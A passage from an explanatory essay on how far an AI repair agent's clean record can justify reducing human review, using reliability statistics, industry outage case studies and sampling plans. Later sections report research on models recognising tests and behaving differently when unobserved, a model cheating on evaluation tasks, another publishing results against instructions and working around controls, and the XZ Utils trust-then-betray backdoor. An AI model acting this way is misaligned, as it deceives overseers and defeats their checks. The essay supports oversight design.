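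The allowance is a number of fixes, so a wider rollout uses it up faster. At 1,000 fixes every six months, an allowance of 3,000 lasts a year and a half. If the company extends the agent to ten times as many servers, the allowance lasts less than two months. Bishop and colleagues show the same effect for a factory that produces cars at a constant rate. An allowance of five times the driving already done lasts only about 1.45 times as long as that driving took, because there are more cars on the road each month.

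Bootstrapping is a good answer to the demand for impossible amounts of testing, but it does not make a severe failure affordable. A 5% chance of losing $10 million over a stage of 500 fixes is an expected loss of $500,000, or $1,000 per fix, the same as in the example at the start. The company would have to require a much smaller chance of failure or begin where a failure costs less. If the worst outcome on its test servers is a $2,000 repair, and the company stops the agent after the first failure, the same 5% chance is an expected loss of at most $100 for the whole stage.

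The method has other limits. A single accident removes all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues have not yet extended it to systems that fail occasionally. It also requires that neither the system nor its use changes between stages, or at least that somebody can show the changes did no harm.

For complex systems that rely on machine learning, the authors do not expect assessors to be very confident that there are no dangerous faults. They suggest assuming a very low failure rate instead of zero, or relying on a separate safety monitor simple enough to verify. With the first option, a clean record improves the prediction only up to a point. If the best rate the assessor can claim is 1 in 1,000, the worst-case calculation never predicts anything better, even after a billion successes. Any further improvement then requires evidence from outside the clean run.

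### Limiting the loss

When nobody can learn the failure rate in time, a company can still reduce the harm a failure would do. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around a computer so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear power guidelines, which did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The owner of the reactor in Littlewood and Wright's paper needed only a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands, because the plant had other defences, including a simpler shutdown system without software.

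For the disk-cleanup agent, a holding area for deleted files could serve a similar purpose. If people can restore any file for at most $2,000, failures cost an average of at most 20 cents per fix at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and at most $2 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Both are well below the $10 price of a review, so the company no longer needs to know which rate is correct.

Rate limits help when one mistake can affect many files. Suppose a faulty search selects 10,000 files worth $10 million in total. If the agent may delete only 50 files an hour and somebody notices the mistake within the first hour, the expected loss is $50,000. The limit is useful only if somebody notices the mistake quickly, so it would do little for files that nobody misses until the end of the quarter.

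Restricting an agent's permissions can rule out some losses. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. An agent whose account has no permission to delete databases can't do this by mistake. If its work requires that permission, the company needs a backup that the same account can't access. Neither measure depends on how many earlier commands the agent ran correctly.

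Multiplying the failure rates of several protections gives the correct combined risk only if the failures are unrelated. For example, if the agent chooses a vital file once in 1,000 fixes, and the backup fails once in 1,000 attempts to restore it, the combined risk would be one in a million if the failures were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams to do the same job tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. The disk-cleanup agent is busiest when disks are full. If the nightly backup also writes to a full disk, the backup is most likely to be missing when the agent is deleting the most files.

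#### Evidence from rehearsals and near misses

Engineers can also create the dangerous situations on purpose, a practice called fault injection. Suppose that one fix in 1,000 involves a file that looks abandoned but isn't, and that the agent deletes one in ten such files. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A thousand ordinary fixes would include about one such file, and the agent would probably leave it alone. But if engineers planted 300 such files on a copy of the system, the agent would delete about 30.

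If it deleted none, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in this situation would be 1%. Since the situation arises in only one fix in 1,000, the bound on this kind of failure across all fixes would be 1 in 100,000. Establishing that bound from ordinary fixes alone would take about 300,000 of them. The estimate holds only if the company knows how often the situation arises and the planted files are as hard to recognise as real ones.

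Repair agents are better suited to such rehearsals than aircraft controls because they receive inputs less often. Aircraft controls process ten or more a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour needs almost 32 years of testing to meet the aviation standard, while one with a single input a month needs 16 days. They add that slow systems usually take longer to test, which reduces the advantage. Rehearsals also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Delaying one copy of Amazon's address program might have revealed the fault before it caused an outage, but an engineer would have had to suspect that a delay mattered.

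Near misses can reveal dangers that nobody planned for. For the disk-cleanup agent, they include the 20 proposals that reviewers rejected, any command that its permissions blocked, and every file that somebody restored from the holding area. These events are much more common than disasters, so a change in their number becomes visible sooner. Developers of self-driving cars similarly record how often a human driver has to take over. Bishop and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish how such measures relate to actual accidents. Ten blocked attempts to delete a database in one month are a clear reason to narrow the agent's autonomy. A month with none is weaker evidence, because the agent may have had no occasion to try.

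## When do changed conditions make the record a poor guide?

A track record averages an agent's results over the conditions it worked in. The average is a good guide as long as future fixes involve those conditions in similar proportions. If the proportions change, the agent's failure rate can rise sharply even though the agent has not changed.

Suppose an agent's fix fails once in 1,000 times under normal load and once in 10 times at peak load. If w is the share of fixes that it carries out at peak, its overall failure rate is

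w × 10% + (1 − w) × 0.1%.

| Share of fixes at peak | Failure rate | Average number of fixes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 336 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 92 |
| 25% | 2.6% | 39 |
| 50% | 5% | 20 |

During the trial, only 2% of the fixes took place at peak, so the recorded failure rate is about 0.3%. In a holiday week, half of the fixes take place at peak, and the failure rate rises to 5%. At 1,000 fixes every six months, or about 38 a week, the company goes from one failure every nine weeks to two in that week.

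The confidence bound does not cover this kind of change because it accounts only for chance within the trial's mix of conditions. For a clean run of 980 fixes, the bound is 0.31%, and the true failure rate for that mix is just below it. But only about 20 of those fixes took place at peak, and 20 clean fixes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%. The failure rate in the holiday week could therefore be as high as 7%. The company can calculate this only if its log includes the load at the time of each fix.

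### A safe action on a busy day

Google's example of draining a cell fits this pattern, because the other cells have to carry the drained cell's traffic. Suppose a region has ten cells that can each handle 100 units of traffic. On an ordinary day each carries 75, and draining one raises the load on the other nine to about 83. At a regional peak each carries 95, and draining one raises the load on the others to about 106, which is more than they can handle. Even a long record of successful drains on ordinary days would not rule out this overload.

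A normally sound automatic repair also did harm during the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a system that checks the machines that distribute traffic and takes unhealthy ones out of service. That morning, new servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so health checks failed on machines that were working properly. The system removed those machines, and connections failed wherever the remaining ones could not carry the load. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal. AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity the system can remove when health checks fail.

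According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's check before each action covers the time of day, active incidents, software releases in progress and how much more unreliability the service can tolerate. For a drain, it also covers the spare capacity of the other cells. The check protects against a regional peak only because engineers already knew that load mattered.

### What can change

An organisation may change the agent itself by giving it a new model, new instructions or new tools. Even a change that reduces mistakes can make the old record misleading. Suppose a new model halves the disk-cleanup agent's harmful proposals, from 20 in 1,000 to 10. Each old mistake involved files that somebody could restore for $50, but each new one involves files that cost $2,000 to rebuild. Without review, the expected loss per 1,000 proposals rises from $1,000 to $20,000.

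The environment can change while the agent stays the same. In its book on site reliability engineering, Google describes a very large database whose engineers left the first of each machine's twelve disks unused to avoid delays. A year later, an automated process took an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and wiped all the data in that cluster at once, although Google had live copies elsewhere. The sign had presumably been reliable on other machines. A disk-cleanup agent that checks when a file was last read could make the same mistake. If an administrator stops a server from recording those dates, which some do to reduce disk activity, every file on it will eventually look abandoned.

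Such changes are constant in a large company. Google's book also describes scripts for setting up new groups of servers, which a central team ran for the teams that owned the services. More than a thousand changes a day affected those systems, and the people running the scripts were no longer experts on the systems. The scripts began to miss steps, but this took a while to slow the work down. Ending review could have a similar effect, because the engineer who approves a deletion may be the one who knows that the accounting program moved to a new folder last week.

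Approval also slows an agent down, and part of its good record may depend on the delay. An engineer who considers proposals one at a time is unlikely to let the agent drain three cells at once. In the region with ten cells, a single drain on an ordinary day is safe, but three simultaneous drains raise the load on the remaining seven to 107.

AWS reports a failure of this kind from the same outage. Its physical servers each hold a lease, a temporary registration with a management system, and renewing one is routine. Many leases expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and about three hours passed before every server had a lease again.

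Repeated fixes can also hide a cause that is getting worse. Suppose a faulty program writes 10 gigabytes of useless logs a day, and the amount doubles every month. Each time the disk fills up, a cleanup agent deletes 300 gigabytes. At first, the disk takes 30 days to fill again. After three months it takes about four days, and after five months less than one, so the disk fills before a nightly agent runs again. Until then, every deletion passes verification, and the record grows fastest just before the method stops working.

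Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, another chapter of the same book, advises engineers to ask whether a response to an alert is a long-term fix or a short-term workaround. It says that if an alert becomes frequent, somebody should find and remove the cause or, if that isn't possible, fully automate the response. A log that counts how often the same fault returns would help a company tell when a workaround has begun to fail.

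Finally, an action class can grow without being renamed, which makes the old successes appear to apply to the new cases. For example, the disk-cleanup agent might have deleted temporary files only on test servers when the company extends the class to database servers, where a running program may still need its temporary files.

### Which differences matter?

Every fix differs from earlier ones in some way, so anyone using the record has to decide which differences to ignore. One deletion can belong to several classes, such as all deletions, deletions on database servers, deletions at the end of a quarter and deletions by the current model, and each class may have a different failure rate. Philosophers call the choice among these classes the reference-class problem.

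A log with enough fixes under two conditions can show that their failure rates differed, but it can't show whether a condition that has never varied matters. Counting every combination of conditions separately doesn't solve this, because five yes-or-no conditions, such as peak or normal load, already produce 32 groups, and the upper bound on the failure rate is high for groups with few fixes.

Engineers who assess self-driving cars face the same choice when they divide their data into "operational slices". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one slice that covers city driving by day on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. In the paper's invented log, a car is in this slice at 14.9 metres per second and in another a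 moment later, at 15.1. The boundary at 15 is convenient, but the car's safety need not change there. Engineers need to know how the system works to defend such boundaries.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company frequently sends out small updates with new detection rules. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The case shows how a series of successful changes can make a different change look safe, although it did not involve an AI agent making repairs.

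In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a template for rules that detect misuse of the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied values for only 20. The tests missed this mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The four rules released in March and April also had a wildcard there, and all worked. One of the two rules released in July required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic validator had passed the rule because it assumed the software would supply 21 values.

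According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company based its July release on the March tests of the template, trust in the validator, and earlier successful releases. The record of successful releases therefore contributed to the decision, but the review does not rank the three grounds, so we can't tell whether CrowdStrike would have acted differently without that record.

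The record was weak evidence for two reasons. Four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, even if all the rules are alike. The company also had no successes with rules that had a specific value in the 21st field. Counting computers instead of rules would have made the record far longer but no more informative, because the wildcard prevented every computer from reaching the fault.

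CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. The company had long released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but detection rules had not gone through the same stages.

By 6 August, CrowdStrike had changed its procedures to test every new rule, even if the first rule built on the same template had passed. It had also begun releasing rules to successively larger groups of customers, waiting after each step, and letting customers decide when and where to accept them. Testing each rule means CrowdStrike no longer has to infer a new rule's safety from earlier ones. Releasing rules in stages limits the damage if a test misses something.

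### How much old evidence survives a change?

After conditions change, a company could keep the whole record or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for an option in between. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through a city in winter without a failure and must now drive there in summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the mix of weather, light and traffic changes. The paper measures driving in "scenarios", each a short sequence of traffic situations.

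The assessor starts with a few beliefs:

- she is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios
- she is 90% sure that the failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter

The second belief has some support because the example assumes that dangerous scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving. She uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how confident she can be that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

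After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, her confidence is 84.4% if she has no winter evidence. It is 89.9% if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. For comparison, after 120 fixes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%.

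The benefit also levels off, and more winter driving eventually adds almost nothing. Winter evidence can reassure the assessor about summer only if summer is no worse. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it is worse, in which case even a car that never failed in winter could be dangerous in summer. To reduce that doubt, she needs to drive in summer or learn more about how the seasons differ.

These results are about cars, and all the inputs are assumptions chosen for an example. The paper is short and omits the proof of its main theorem. It covers only a change of environment and leaves software updates to future work, so it doesn't show how much the old record should count after a company replaces its agent's model. A company could make a comparable argument if it moved the disk-cleanup agent to a second data centre with similar servers and fewer critical files. It could not make that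 argument for an agent about to work at peak load, because nobody would be 90% sure that peak load is no worse than the earlier conditions.

#### What the log leaves out

An old record's usefulness also depends on how detailed it is. Salako and Muhammad study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. They ask what happens if the log counts the failures but omits their type.

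Leaving failure types out of the log makes no difference to the result if there have been no failures. After a single failure, it can make the assessor far too optimistic. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the assessor would need about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If she knows the type, she needs about 10 trillion.

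In a less favourable version, no number of further successes is enough, because the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake. If the monitor then makes that mistake, the most cautious conclusion is that it is not a good monitor and that even a long series of successes might be luck.

The figures are again illustrative, and real monitors would not have targets calibrated this way. But a repair agent's log can have the same gap. "One harmful deletion" could mean a temporary file that somebody restored in ten minutes or a backup that the agent deleted because it misread a date. The company needs to know which it was to judge whether the failure is likely to recur under new conditions. Salako and Muhammad recommend storing, where practical, the software version, inputs and operating conditions with every decision.

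Their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the environment, so somebody has to notice when such a change has happened.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in an agent or its surroundings that moves the failure rate away from the one in the record. A company can look for it in the outcomes, for example by raising an alarm whenever at least two of the last 50 fixes have failed. Any particular set of 50 fixes has about a 1% chance of triggering the alarm at the trial's failure rate of 0.3%, and a 72% chance at a rate of 5%. But the alarm can't sound before the second failure, which at a rate of 5% comes after 40 fixes on average. At 38 fixes a week, that takes just over a week, so the holiday week might be over by then.

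Monitoring the conditions is often faster. If five of the first ten fixes in the holiday week take place at peak, the mix has almost certainly changed, because the chance of that would be less than one in a million if the share were still 2%. By then, however, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the ten fixes has failed. Checking the load before each fix avoids this delay, but a company can check in advance only for conditions it already knows are dangerous.

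Regular tests can detect a decline in the agent itself. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google runs its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release new versions. These tests follow changes in the company's systems more closely than a fixed set would, but they still consist of past incidents.

Averages can hide drift that affects only a few fixes. In Google's example, a website responds in a tenth of a second on average, but 1% of its requests take five seconds. Google recommends counting requests in bands by response time. A company could similarly report failures separately for peak and normal load, since a rise in the peak failure rate from 10% to 20% would move the trial's overall rate only from 0.3% to 0.5%.

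Google also prefers simple alerts to systems that try to learn their own thresholds, and suggests removing alerts and data collection that engineers rarely use (for some teams, less than once a quarter). This keeps engineers from ignoring alarms, but an autonomous agent may then lose the alert that covers a rare and dangerous condition.

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows that a fast detector can achieve little when a change spreads quickly. Cloudflare (2025) describes a file that helps its network recognise automated visitors. A database query generated the file every five minutes, and the company sent each version to all its machines. At that pace, a month of good files would be a clean run of more than 8,600, with a bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database, and the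 query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic. When duplicates pushed a file past 200 traits, the limit for the software that handles customers' traffic, that software failed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
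| 14:24 | Engineers stop the distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows normally again |

The test detected the failure in three minutes, but by then the faulty file had reached the whole network. Finding the cause took almost three hours. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so the query produced good files on some runs and bad ones on others, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack.

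An alarm can come long after the mistake if the harm is delayed. Suppose a new version of the accounting program stores its quarterly figures in a folder that the disk-cleanup agent empties. The program doesn't try to read them until the end of the quarter, and by then the agent may have made another 500 deletions. The company could have suspended the agent's autonomy when it installed the new version, but only if somebody had realised that a change to the accounting program affected a tool for deleting old files.

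## Could the system behave differently once it is trusted?

Promoting an agent changes the conditions it works under. The disk-cleanup agent's 980 successes all happened under review, so it could have the same record even if it behaves well only when reviewed.

A model could behave differently once it is trusted even if it has nothing like a human plan to do so. If training rewarded it mainly when somebody checked its results, it may have learned to be careful only when it sees signs of a check. Somebody could also have tampered with the model so that it misbehaves when it receives a certain signal. The same arithmetic applies in each case.

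### When a success is not evidence

A success makes an agent more credible only if a trustworthy agent was more likely to achieve it than an untrustworthy one. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a success if the agent is untrustworthy, divided by the probability if it is trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, after n successes,

odds that the agent is untrustworthy = original odds × (likelihood ratio)^n.

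Suppose the company sees a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the agent will do serious harm once review ends. The 1% is invented, since nobody has measured such a figure for repair agents. Suppose also that, under review, an agent that would later do such harm and one that wouldn't both make harmless proposals 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio for each success is then 0.98/0.98, or 1. After 980 successes the odds are 1/99 × 1^980 = 1/99, so the chance is still 1%, as it would be after a million. Failures under review would not change it either, because both kinds of agent fail equally often.

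The result changes if an untrustworthy agent sometimes does visible harm even under review. For simplicity, the table assumes that a trustworthy agent never does such harm.

| How often an untrustworthy agent does visible harm under review | Suspicion after 980 clean fixes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 fixes | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.91% |
| Never | 1% |

The company can't tell from the record which row applies, because 980 clean fixes would look the same in all four. A longer record would eventually help in the third row, but never in the fourth.

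### Earning trust in order to use it

Economists described this problem before AI agents existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, judging only by that person's actions. People become credible by giving accurate information or doing useful work, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. The theory also describes when the enemy should "cash in" on that reputation. An informant might report truthfully on a dozen small matters so that he is believed when he lies about the one that decides a battle.

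Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study how stakes should grow in a relationship where one player knows the facts and the other, who may secretly be biased, makes the decisions. A biased decision reveals the bias and ends the flow of honest information, so a biased decision-maker may act fairly while larger decisions still lie ahead. If the possible conflict of interest is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is bad enough, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them.

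This partly supports gradual promotion, since even an untrustworthy partner does useful work in the meantime. The biased player also gives in to temptation some of the time, so each fair decision is evidence of trustworthiness, with a likelihood ratio below 1. But this holds only when the stakes are high enough to tempt the player. An agent that would misuse access to a customer database gains nothing by misusing a folder of temporary files, so its restraint with the files is little evidence that it would show restraint with the database.

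Both models assume a party that has aims and weighs future gains against present ones. They show how a good record can mislead, but not whether any repair agent works this way.

#### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression library that many versions of Linux include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a reconstruction published days after the attack's discovery, starts in October 2021, when a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in a first, harmless patch. According to the timeline, the patches that followed seem fine even in retrospect, and Lasse Collin, who maintained the project unpaid, accepted them. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and urged him to hand over control.

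By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was a co-maintainer and could add code without anybody's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan hid a backdoor among the project's test files. It let the attacker run commands on an affected machine without logging in. The developer Andres Freund reported it about five weeks later, after it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux.

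Stricter review of the early patches would probably have found nothing, because they appear to have been good. People complained about delays, and Collin did have too little time, as he said himself, but that was no evidence that Jia Tan was trustworthy. A company that stops reviewing an AI system's fixes because the queue is too long likewise treats a shortage of time as evidence that the system can be trusted.

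XZ Utils is a single case, and the attacker was presumably a person or a group with a plan. We can't use it to estimate how often trusted contributors turn out to be hostile, let alone how often AI agents would.

### What researchers have found in AI systems

To behave differently once trusted, an agent needs some cue that its situation has changed. Most research on such cues concerns whether an agent can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

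In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. The researchers measured only what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

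*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines what OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning, without being asked, during one part of its training, before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. This part of training included no tests of the model's conduct. Over the course of it, however, the share of runs whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% when the model's conduct was being tested. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability.

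The finding matters because training for ability alone produced the change, but it is weak evidence of worse behaviour. In one test scenario, the rate of bad actions fluctuated during training but ended close to where it began. Reasoning about oversight or scoring was also rare in real use, appearing in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model complies with requests when it appears to be observed and when it does not. Only five had a gap above 1%. Knecht and colleagues found that a model's stated recognition of a test had limited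 effect on its behaviour.

A repair agent may not need to tell tests from real work to behave differently once it is trusted. Its repairs are real both before and after promotion, and only the approval step changes. If the agent has to request approval and wait for an answer, it can easily tell when approval is required. These studies show that models can pick up subtler cues than this one, but they don't show that repair agents respond to it, because none compared the same agent's repairs with and without an approver.

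#### Misbehaviour that was visible

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup, by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

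| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The result shows how much a count of successful fixes can depend on how it treats fixes that passed by a forbidden method. The model's own actions undermined the check here, which is different from a flawed check passing a bad fix by accident. The result doesn't show that routine fixes involve much cheating, since METR's tasks can take a skilled person many hours and the wording of instructions may affect the rate. It also doesn't show that the model behaves differently once it is trusted, because the model cheated while METR was testing it.

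METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open. If OpenAI and METR could detect cheating and concealment, they would probably also detect something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

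OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took actions that its instructions or technical restrictions were meant to prevent. In one case, a user told it to post results only on an internal channel, but it published them on a public site because the benchmark called for public posting. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows whole sessions rather than single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

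The case is good evidence that a good record on short tasks may not predict behavior on long ones. OpenAI also points out that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve, so approving fixes one at a time can miss the problem. But the model's persistence over a long task seems to explain the failures better than the idea that it was waiting to be trusted. In one incident, the model told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was working around a control. An agent that restarts a server and stops has far fewer opportunities to do this.

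An outsider can also exploit the company's trust in a sound agent by imitating the conditions that trigger a trusted fix, causing the agent to delete or restart something the attacker has chosen. A record from months without an attack provides no evidence about this risk.

### How much weight a small suspicion deserves

#### Leaving little to exploit

A company can tolerate a suspicion it cannot reduce if the agent has access to little of value. Suppose the company sees a 1% chance that a disk-cleanup agent will betray it once. If the agent's narrow credentials limit the damage to $5,000, the expected loss is at most $50, the cost of five reviews. If its account could erase a $10 million database, the expected loss is $100,000, enough to pay for 10,000 reviews, or five years of reviews at the agent's pace.

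Limiting what an agent's account can reach is the most dependable safeguard, because it works whatever the agent's motives are. But the company has to know what the agent can actually reach, which can be hard to establish. XZ Utils includes a compression library that, on some Linux systems, was loaded by the program that handles remote logins, so a change to the library could give access to the whole machine. OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its restrictions that earlier, less persistent models had not found. A company should therefore have somebody try to break the limits on an agent's account before relying on them.

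#### Ordinary error is more common

For cheap, reversible fixes, ordinary mistakes are probably a more pressing worry than a betrayal once the system is trusted. If 2% of proposals are harmful and each harmful one means restoring a file for $50, ordinary mistakes cost $1,000 per 1,000 unreviewed proposals. A 1% chance of a single betrayal would have the same expected cost only if the betrayal did $100,000 of damage. Because the record measures ordinary mistakes, it should be the main factor in deciding how much autonomy to allow for such fixes.

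As the agent improves, possible betrayal accounts for a larger share of the expected loss. If better instructions cut the rate of harmful proposals to 1 in 10,000, ordinary errors would cost only $5 per 1,000 proposals. At the same 1% suspicion, a betrayal that did $500 of damage would add an equal expected loss. A company whose agent has an excellent record therefore has more reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

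#### Evidence from outside the record

Some of that evidence comes from how the developer trained the model. METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the model's written reasoning, because doing so would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise warn that such training may only make a model better at avoiding detection. In one scenario that tested whether o3 would falsify records, bad actions fell from 95.2% of runs late in the ability training to 0.7% in the released version, and written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had come to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions more generally that a model that never mentions a test may still recognise one.

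Inspecting a model's internal activity avoids relying on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes did better than chance in all six models studied. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed how safely the model behaved. A similar experiment could look for signals linked to human approval and then suppress them.

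For now, though, inspecting a model's internals can raise a suspicion more easily than remove one. A probe can show that a model distinguishes two situations, but not that it would do harm in either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness is several partly related phenomena, so a single probe may miss some. Most companies that buy a repair agent also cannot access the model's internals and must rely on the developer.

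Tests that resemble real work are more practical. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next response. When asked to spot tests, a model labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones. The team also replayed coding sessions, with a second model imitating the tools' responses. When the second model had enough information about the original session, another model could not tell the imitation from the original.

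A company could use such replays to run the disk-cleanup agent in its autonomous setting on past incidents, where a harmful deletion would destroy nothing. Suppose half of all untrustworthy agents would misbehave in the replay, and 1% of trustworthy agents would appear to. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.5/0.99, so a pass lowers a 1% suspicion that the agent is untrustworthy to 0.51%, which 980 reviewed successes could not do. A failure raises the suspicion to 34%. Further passes on similar replays would add less, because an agent that recognised the first as a test would probably recognise the next.

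Like any trial of limited length, replays will still miss very rare failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

The company can also remove the most obvious cue by moving approval outside the agent. The agent then submits every fix the same way and receives the same response whether a person or an automatic rule approved it. If the agent can't tell which fixes a person will review, its reviewed fixes become evidence about its unreviewed ones. But it can still tell a temporary file from a customer database, and it may behave differently depending on which one it is changing.

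## Where has a good record already been allowed to reduce checking?

A company can review a random sample of an agent's fixes and learn something about the rest, as long as the agent can't tell which fixes a person will review. Factories have used sampling this way since the 1940s. Aviation regulators and the state of Utah have also reduced checking in response to good records, under their own rules.

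### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, an inspector examines every item until a chosen number in a row, i, are free of defects, and then examines only a fraction, f, of the items. If a sampled item is defective, the inspector returns to examining every item until another i in a row are free of defects.

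Mikami (1956) notes in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that the plan works only if inspection doesn't destroy the item. Reviewing a proposed fix meets this condition, since the agent can still apply the fix afterwards.

Let p be the defect rate. A period of full inspection lasts, on average, as long as the wait for a streak of i successes. A period of sampling lasts 1 / (f × p) items on average, because the inspector has to pick an item that is also defective. Dividing the inspected items in one full cycle by all the items in it gives the average fraction inspected:

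F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i).

If the inspector replaces every defective item found with a good one, the defect rate of the goods that leave the factory is

p × (1 − F).

Suppose i is 50, f is 10% and 2% of items are defective. On average, full inspection lasts 87 items and the sampling that follows lasts 500, of which the inspector examines 50. The inspector therefore examines 137 of every 587 items, or about 23%, and 1.5% of the outgoing items are still defective.

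If the disk-cleanup company had used this plan, its reviewers would have read about 234 of the 1,000 proposals, and about 15 harmful deletions would have gone through. At $10 per review and $50 per harmful deletion, the plan costs $3,100 in total, no review costs $1,000 and full review costs $10,000. At $2,000 per harmful deletion, the plan costs $33,000, no review costs $40,000 and full review costs $10,000. In both cases, either no review or full review is cheaper than the plan, as Deming's all-or-nothing rule implies when the defect rate is known and steady. Dodge's plan is more useful when the rate is unknown or may change, because the amount of inspection adjusts automatically.

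| Defect rate of the line | Share inspected | Defect rate of outgoing items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
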